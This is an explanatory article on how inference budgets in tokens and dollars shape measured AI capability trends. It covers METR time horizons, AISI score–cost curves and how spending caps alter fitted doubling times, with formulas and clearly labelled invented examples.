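# Extrapolating AI capability trends when scores depend on inference spending

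## What is a capability trend line, and where does spending enter it?

A capability trend line is a line that forecasters fit to the test scores of successive AI models and extend into the future. Each model is one point, plotted by release date and score. The best-known trend line tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. Forecasters have used it to estimate when AI could do a month of a programmer's work. A model's score depends on how good the model is and how much computing the testers let it use. Most current models score higher when they can work longer on a task.

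### Models, agents and tokens

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and today's models mostly learn how to do this from data. Developers first train a model, and people then use it, which engineers call inference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most gains over the past decade came from larger training runs, but more and more now come from further training of existing models and from extra computing at the time of use. This extra computing is called inference compute, or test-time compute in many papers.

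Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a token count is a useful measure of how much work a model has done. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more tokens but lets them solve harder problems.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. A language model produces only text, so to do this it needs a scaffold, the software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, counts all of an agent's fixed code as scaffold (or "harness"), including the standing instructions placed before each request.

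A simple scaffold runs a loop in which the model writes a command and the software executes it and returns the output, until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested most of their models this way. For one model they used a more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, in which the model proposes six commands at each step and scores each command twice, and the software then runs the highest-scoring one. The choice of scaffold therefore affects how many tokens each step uses.

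The token budget is the largest number of tokens an agent may use on one task before the software stops it. On a set of AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports averages from 3.2 million tokens per task for GPT-5.5 to 29.4 million for GLM, a Chinese model. Eight million tokens is roughly six Bibles of text, according to the host of AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of Kwa's co-authors.

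Tokens turn into dollars by a simple sum, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out as follows:

cost of a task = sum over all steps of (input price × tokens read + output price × tokens written) + cost of any tools used

Reading often adds more to an agent's bill than one would guess, because the model typically rereads much of the run's record at each step. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and an agent takes 50 steps, reading 40,000 tokens and writing 1,000 each time. The reading then costs $4 and the writing 50 cents. Caching, which lets the provider reuse its work on text the model has already read, can lower the bill considerably. Prices also differ between models, so two agents with the same token budget can have quite different bills. Anyone who wants to hold spending fixed therefore has to choose whether to fix tokens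 or dollars.

### From scores to a line

To make a trend line, a tester runs each model on the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and reduces the outcome to one number. A forecaster plots these numbers against release dates, often keeping only the models that led the field when they came out, and fits a line. If the quantity grows by multiples, the forecaster fits the line to its logarithm, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time:

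doubling time = time elapsed ÷ log₂(later value ÷ earlier value)

A quantity that rises from 1 to 4 in a year has doubled twice, so its doubling time is six months.

For long forecasts, the slope of the trend line matters much more than its height. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, to which they gave a time horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, a successor would need about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, to reach a working month of 167 hours. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

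Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to drawing a capability trend line. Their tasks tend to be of similar difficulty, so models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them within a few years, and the line can't rise much further. Rein explains in the interview that researchers were left comparing one benchmark with the next by intuition. They lacked a single vertical axis on which to place both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025.

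### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), where most of Kwa's co-authors work, proposed human working time as that axis. Its method has four steps.

The first step is to time people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no successful human run.

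Next, each agent attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task in the original study. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks that give partial credit, the researchers set the pass mark at the level of human performance.

The third step turns these results into a curve. For each agent, METR fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

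probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and h and β are numbers specific to the agent. The fit picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, as METR (2026) explains in a March note on modelling assumptions. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

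The last step is to read off the horizon. For an imaginary agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86, using natural logarithms, the curve gives a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, 80% on a 12-minute task and about 23% on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. A gap of that size is normal, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. Both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. As METR (2026) points out in a January note on the method's limitations, this means that better results on very long tasks can lower an agent's estimated 80% horizon.

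A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs or can work unattended. METR warns against that misreading on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run can even be a bad sign, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

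The 50% is an average across tasks, and success rates on individual tasks can be far from it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The original trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of twelve leading models by release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The fitted line doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. Extended forward, the line reaches a horizon of one working month in about mid-2029. It would get there considerably sooner if the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 reflects the underlying trend, but seven models were too few to determine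 whether it does.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, extended the line this way in January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and guessed 24. By early March, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measurement is becoming more difficult.

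A straight line on a logarithmic scale treats every tenfold increase in task length as the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some bends in the trend line may come from the choice of scale.

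Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single point. This is reasonable for errors in the choice of tasks, because an unusually easy set raises every model's horizon together and leaves the slope about the same. Spending is different because a larger budget may not help every model by the same factor. The formula above has no term for spending, so the fitted h describes a model with a particular scaffold and budget. METR sets the budget high and then checks whether the agent had enough tokens. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's best performance, but it doesn't show the trend at a fixed price. Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, raised this worry with Rein: if each doubling of task length also doubled the cost, models might one day be able to do a month-long task, but hiring a person would be cheaper.

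### One pair of models, four answers

The figures below are invented. Model A comes out in 2025 and model B one year later. A tester measures each model's 50% time horizon at three spending limits.

| Spending limit per task | Model A (2025) | Model B (one year later) | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 2 times | 12 months |
| $10 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 times | 6 months |
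| $100 | 1.5 hours | 12 hours | 8 times | 4 months |

*Invented data for two imaginary models.*

Each row is a fair measurement of the same two models. A tester with $1 to spend per task would report that the horizon doubles every year. The reported doubling time would be six months with $10 per task and four months with $100. These differences grow quickly when the lines are extended. For a third model another year later, the predicted horizons are 2, 16 and 96 hours.

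The fourth answer comes from reading across the rows. Model A needs $10 per task to reach a one-hour horizon and model B needs $1, so the price of that performance has fallen tenfold in a year. This is also a rate of progress, but it is measured in dollars and can't be compared with a doubling time until we know the budget used to calculate the doubling time.

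## How does an AI agent's score change when it may spend more?

A larger budget raises an agent's score much more on some benchmarks than on others. A score–cost curve plots a model's score against the amount it may spend on each task. Some curves are still rising at tens of millions of tokens per task. Others reach a plateau, where more spending adds almost nothing, within the first 16,000 tokens.

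### AISI's experiment

The broadest set of these curves comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 on five benchmarks. They added AISI's existing results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

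TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. HealthBench contains medical conversations, which a second model grades against doctors' criteria. The first cybersecurity benchmark consists of 71 short exercises. The second is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step exercise that Folkerts and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*.

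Token caps, which counted everything the model read and wrote, ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. Each model attempted every task five times, or ten times on the main benchmarks, which had two feedback conditions. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. This technique, called context compaction, lets a run continue long after the full record would no longer fit.

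On the main benchmarks, a model could also submit many answers in one run. In the first feedback condition, the scaffold returned only a confirmation that the answer was saved. In the second, it reported whether the answer was correct (or the points earned, on HealthBench) and ended the run at the first fully correct one. A run also ended if the model kept submitting the same answer, as judged by a second model.

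For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. Most of the curves then follow from a simple count:

score at budget t = runs with a correct answer within t tokens ÷ all runs

One set of long runs is therefore enough to draw the whole curve. Under this rule, a model keeps credit for a correct answer even if it later replaces it with a wrong one, so the curve can never fall. That is generous when the model isn't told which answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, and solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

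### Which benchmarks reward a larger budget?

The table compares each benchmark's usual published limit with the cap in this experiment. Where published limits vary, it uses the highest.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Cap in the experiment | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
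| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

*Averages over six models and both feedback conditions, from McFadyen and colleagues. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.*

TerminalBench scores rose little, but the budget grew by only a little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain was about as large as FrontierMath's, although this estimate is rough because the range of budgets was so narrow. The measured effect of spending also depends on the starting budget, and is strong for an evaluator who starts from 1 million tokens but almost absent for one who starts from the longest published limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports an improvement of about 25%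 on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain in the table, since it is based on 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models. The HealthBench result is much clearer, because all six models' scores plateaued within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens.

On the 71 short cybersecurity exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score rose over the last doubling of the budget at a rate of at least one point per tenfold increase. This is a low threshold, since a gain of 0.3 points from that doubling meets it. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model levelled off at a low score and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one. AISI said performance was still rising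 at that limit, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, so I would not put much weight on Mythos Preview's plateau.

In an earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from before November 2025 gained less from the largest budgets than newer ones did.

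If each doubling of the token limit adds the same number of points, further gains quickly become expensive. AISI gives the example of a model that might solve 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 points after that would take another 100 million. A single run is still cheap, at around $10 on average with the 50-million limit and never more than $60, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

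Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants the work done cheaply, but it can be too small to show the most a model can do.

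### One long run or several fresh ones

A tester can spend a larger budget on one longer run or on several separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. At the full caps, splitting the budget raised the solve rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, ten runs solved more tasks than one only near the cap, because each attempt needs millions of tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from separate attempts on all five benchmarks.

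Very long runs may eventually lose this advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures progress in Elo, a rating scale from chess, and proves that making independent attempts and keeping the best raises the rating linearly with the logarithm of tokens. After the first few compactions, agents improved no faster than this, while human contestants on programming-contest tasks improved faster. On one packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. The best number of sessions therefore depends on the budget, and a curve based on single runs can understate the score achievable with the same spending.

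### How newer models change the curve

McFadyen and colleagues divide the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve, meaning that it solves them in at least two runs. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few output tokens it needs when it succeeds. Better reach and reliability raise the curve, while better efficiency shifts it left, so the same score costs less.

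| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Short cyber exercises | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

*Estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on a task of average difficulty, converted from the regression results of McFadyen and colleagues.*

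They conclude that reach and reliability account for most of the progress. Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cyber exercises, reach improved most on the harder tasks. But gains measured in points can't be compared directly with percentage savings in tokens, so the conclusion rests on how many benchmarks showed each improvement. The token savings were sometimes large, which matters a lot when forecasting what a fixed budget will buy. On the 27 cyber exercises that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest.

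These averages hide some declines. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Studies disagree somewhat about whether newer models also gain more from each extra token. AISI finds that they do, so its estimated rate of cyber progress is faster at larger budgets. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. The choice of tasks may explain much of the difference. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, newer models had clearly steeper curves on the cyber exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but showed little or no such pattern on the other three benchmarks.

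### Why longer tasks need more tokens

A longer task usually takes more steps, and each step lengthens the record that the model rereads. Suppose every step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole record each time. Fifty steps then use about 1.3 million tokens and 100 steps use about 5 million, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the tokens. Compaction limits this growth by keeping the record within a fixed size. Once the record reaches that size, total token use rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

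In practice, rereading accounts for most of the total. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The average run used 27.2 million tokens, and the models wrote only about 0.5% of all the tokens counted. The median run with GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in one scaffold and 4.8 million in another, so a token budget means little unless the tester also names the scaffold.

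AISI looked for a general rule linking human working time to tokens. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it took the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve the task. The results followed a power law:

tokens needed = k × (human time)ᵃ

The constant k sets the overall level, and AISI's fits give an exponent a of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task twice as long needs twice as many tokens if a is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if a is 0.7. The table shows what this implies if a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens.

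| Human time | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 57,000 tokens | 17,000 tokens |
| One hour | 1 million | 1 million |
| One working week (40 hours) | 13 million | 40 million |

According to AISI's summary, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week-long task billions. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the fitted law. Even with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour task would need a billion tokens only if a one-hour task needed 25 million. The law may describe the successes that used the fewest tokens, while the summary describes more typical use. The fitted exponent could also be too low, because a task that needs more tokens than the cap never produces a success and so is missing from the data.

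The table can be checked against a longer task, The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model in AISI's tests completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens per human hour, which is a little above the upper column of the table. At that rate, a billion tokens would correspond to about 17 working weeks of human work.

MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI and METR, already uses budgets of that size. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, though it can run the original and check its work against some of the tests. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to do this without AI. The best versions failed one test out of 2,001, so they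 don't strictly count as solutions. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas many software benchmarks stop an agent after $1 to $10.

AISI cites a MirrorCode run of up to a billion tokens in which a recent model made progress that earlier models could not. The MirrorCode programs are open source, so models have probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch AI found that models also succeeded on programs they showed no sign of having memorized, but it can't rule out that memorization helped somewhat.

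A fixed budget cuts off longer tasks first because they generally need more tokens. A tester who records the interrupted runs as ordinary failures will underestimate the model's time horizon.

### When a flat curve is not the model's limit

A score can stop rising because the model has reached the limit of its ability or because the run has reached a limit other than the token budget. On MirrorCode's public leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens per attempt but only seven days. The 19-day run would have hit the time limit first, so raising the token budget would have made no difference.

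Agents in SWE-Marathon had between two and ten hours, and Desai and colleagues attribute 31% of the 526 failures they classified to running out of time. Some of these runs might have failed even with more time. One scaffold produced 63 of the 83 timeouts they examined closely, and about a third of its commands repeated earlier ones.

Scores can also rise less with extra spending when the model gets no feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it was not. Without feedback, a model may stop at a wrong answer. Such feedback is realistic for code that can be tested, but much less so for open-ended expert questions.

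HealthBench shows how hard a plateau can be to interpret. At least 99.5% of its runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, so hardly any came near the cap of 10 million tokens. Dividing the budget between ten fresh runs raised the share of cases with an answer above the pass mark from 50% to 78%. Some of that gain may come from noise in the grader's scores, because taking the best of ten favours answers that the grader happened to overrate.

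An agent's token use is also easy to confuse with its token budget. Within each SWE-Marathon task, the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, against 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. This doesn't mean that a larger budget lowers the success rate, because an agent that finds a solution can stop early, while one that is stuck keeps using tokens until something ends the run.

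The most useful check is to see why the unsuccessful runs ended. If many of them hit a limit on tokens, turns or time, the tester can raise that limit and see whether the score changes. Outsiders often can't make this check from published results. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report scores on these benchmarks and found that 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no limit on turns.

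## Why does the budget change the slope of a trend?

Spending can change the slope of a trend line in two ways. First, testers may let newer models spend more than older ones, so part of the measured improvement comes from the larger budget. Second, even if every model gets the same budget, a larger budget makes the slope steeper when newer models gain more from extra spending than older ones did.

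### When budgets rise between measurements

Let H(x, t) be the time horizon of the best model available at date t when it may spend x per task. If x also changes over time, the chain rule of calculus splits the growth of the horizon into two parts:

d ln H/dt = ∂ln H/∂t + e × d ln x/dt

The left side is the growth rate that a forecaster reads off the trend line. The first term on the right is the growth rate at a fixed budget. The second is the growth rate of the budget multiplied by the elasticity e, the percentage rise in the horizon for a 1% rise in spending.

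Suppose the horizon doubles twice a year at a fixed budget, testers triple the budget every year, and e is 0.5. Tripling the budget is 1.58 doublings, which add 0.5 × 1.58 = 0.79 doublings of the horizon a year. The horizon then doubles about 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months instead of every 6. Over two years, it grows 48-fold, compared with 16-fold at a fixed budget.

The 4.3-month trend is a sound basis for a forecast if budgets keep tripling every year and e stays the same, but budgets would then be 243 times as large after five years. A forecaster who extends the line without looking at the budget unknowingly assumes that budgets will keep growing this fast.

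A token budget can grow even when spending doesn't. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a token budget that grows exponentially because dollar budgets rise while better hardware and more efficient software make each token cheaper. If the dollar budget rises by half each year and the price of a token halves, the token budget triples. If the dollar budget stayed fixed, the token budget would still double each year. The elasticity and the budget growth in the formula therefore have to use the same unit, either tokens or dollars.

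FrontierMath is a clear example of a rising budget. According to McFadyen and colleagues, its original scaffold allowed only 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the limit that later became standard.

AISI's results on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber exercise, show the effects of both better models and larger budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8, a 5.8-fold gain at a fixed budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens added up to 59%. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%, a tester who gave it 100 million tokens and GPT-4o only 10 million would report a 9.2-fold gain, though most of the improvement would still come from the better model. Neither the 5.8-fold nor the 9.2-fold gain is suitable for extrapolation, because the steps aren't equally difficult and the score can't exceed 32.

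The elasticity also varies with the budget. *When Agents Slow Down* found that agents kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that further multiplications of the budget eventually produced smaller gains. The study measures Elo ratings, so it doesn't give an elasticity for time horizons, but it is still a good reason not to apply an elasticity measured between 1 million and 10 million tokens to a budget of 100 million.

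### When newer models gain more from spending

The invented table in the first section shows how the slope can vary when both models have the same budget. When the limit rises from $10 to $100, model A's horizon rises from 1 hour to 1.5 and model B's from 4 hours to 12. The elasticity over that range is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of the budget increase:

model A: ln 1.5 ÷ ln 10 = 0.18

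model B: ln 3 ÷ ln 10 = 0.48

Model B came out a year later, so the elasticity rose by 0.30 in a year. This explains the difference between the two trends:

extra doublings per year = yearly rise in elasticity × log₂(larger budget ÷ smaller budget)

Here that is 0.30 × 3.32, or about one extra doubling a year, so the horizon doubles twice a year at $10 and three times a year at $100.

The slope changes only when the gain from spending differs between older and newer models. If both models had the same high elasticity of 0.48, the larger budget would triple both horizons, and the line would move up without becoming steeper.

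Some evidence suggests that newer models gain more from extra budget than older ones do. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, reached a plateau early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. In cybersecurity, AISI says that extra budget rarely changed results until late 2025, but that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limits. METR (2026) similarly says, in a July note on measures of AI ability, that there is some reason to think new models can reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price.

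Both problems can occur in the same comparison. Suppose a tester measures model A with a $10 budget and model B with a $100 budget. The horizon rises from 1 hour to 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of 3.3 months, shorter than any in the table.

The share of this 12-fold gain that comes from spending depends on whether the model or the budget changes first. Switching from model A to model B at $10 multiplies the horizon by 4, and raising the budget to $100 then triples it, so spending contributes a factor of 3. If the budget rises first, spending contributes only a factor of 1.5, and switching to model B at $100 then contributes a factor of 8. Both calculations are correct, and both multiply to 12.

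On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 44% of the growth in the first calculation and 16% in the second. The shares differ because model B is better at using a large budget, and that ability is counted toward spending in the first calculation and toward the model in the second. The geometric mean of the two answers, a factor of 5.7 for the model and 2.1 for spending, is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't show which split is right. Anyone who reports how much progress came from spending should say which model's score–cost curve they used.

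### How a cap lowers the measured horizon

A token or time limit affects a trend partly through how testers score unfinished runs. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that find bugs in other code, follows a common rule. When it applies limits of 10 to 50 minutes, it counts any run unfinished at the cutoff as unsuccessful and keeps all 300 tasks in the denominator. This rule is right for measuring what an agent can do in 10 minutes, but it underestimates what the agent could do with more time.

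Budget limits can interrupt many runs. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long computer tasks, 518 of 660 unresolved runs hit the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working. Some of those agents were probably stuck, so more time might not have made most of these runs succeed.

Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a token cap mostly interrupts runs on long tasks. The example below shows how this affects the time horizon of an imaginary agent that attempts equal numbers of tasks at three lengths, first without a cap and then under each of two caps. The last two rows come from fitting METR's logistic curve to each column.

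| | No cap | Loose cap | Tight cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 4 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 34 minutes |

*Invented data for one imaginary agent.*

The loose cap reduces the 50% horizon by almost a third. But it raises the 80% horizon slightly, although no success rate rises. The extra failures on long tasks make the fitted curve steeper, and a steeper curve can predict more success on short tasks. Once the cap is tight enough to interrupt one-hour tasks as well, both horizons fall sharply.

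METR's data show the same sensitivity to where failures occur. In its March note, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these hypothetical results are strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

The same cap can affect two generations of models differently. An older model would fail most long tasks anyway, so the cap prevents few successes. A newer model could finish many of them with enough tokens, so the cap lowers its horizon by a larger factor and makes the trend line too shallow. Better token efficiency counteracts this effect, because a model that needs fewer tokens is less likely to reach the cap.

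Both effects appear in the results for AISI's six longest cyber tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same cap. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so the cap had caused its failures on that task.

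Statisticians can also record an interrupted run as censored, which means only that the agent had not succeeded by the time it stopped. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for runs that reach a step limit, because testers fix that limit in advance, regardless of how the agent is doing. It excludes runs that ended because the agent produced unusable output, since that suggests the agent was struggling.

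Censoring avoids counting every interrupted run as a failure, but it can't show what would have happened if the run had continued. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using just 20 runs censored at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. However, they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could solve. Short runs may therefore be enough to rank two models without showing how far apart their horizons would be at a large budget.

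### AISI's test at two budgets

AISI has measured how much the budget changes the slope of an actual trend. The trend is in 80% time horizons on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

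In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 at the 2.5-million-token limit. In November 2025, it had estimated 8 months. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024. The 4.7-month estimate predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both well above the trend.

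AISI later compared horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the fitted frontier trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

A trend that is 60% steeper has 1.6 times as many doublings a year. The 4.7-month doubling time covers an earlier and longer period than this comparison, so dividing it by 1.6 to get 2.9 months would not reliably give the horizon's doubling time at 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...*, a news report on the study, gives separate doubling times for the models in the comparison.

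| Measure | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| 80% horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Doubling time for the past year's models | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

*Horizons from AISI, doubling times from The Decoder.*

Even at the small budget, the past year's models improved much faster than the 4.7-month trend. The choice of budget still greatly affects the forecast. Using the middle of each range, a six-month extrapolation would take the frontier horizon from 2 hours to about 10 at the small budget, and from 14 hours to about 230 at the large one.

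In the frontier figures, a 20-fold increase in tokens raised the horizon 7-fold, an elasticity of about 0.65. A separate cyber study by Lyptus Research suggests a similar or somewhat larger effect. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's 50% horizon grew from 3.1 hours to 10.5, an elasticity of about 0.76. Lyptus estimated that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 at the lower limit. We can't tell from one model's gain whether that trend would be steeper at the higher limit.

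I find AISI's evidence convincing on the direction in which the budget changes the slope, but the 60% figure is quite uncertain because the comparison covers few models. The Decoder names five: GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8.

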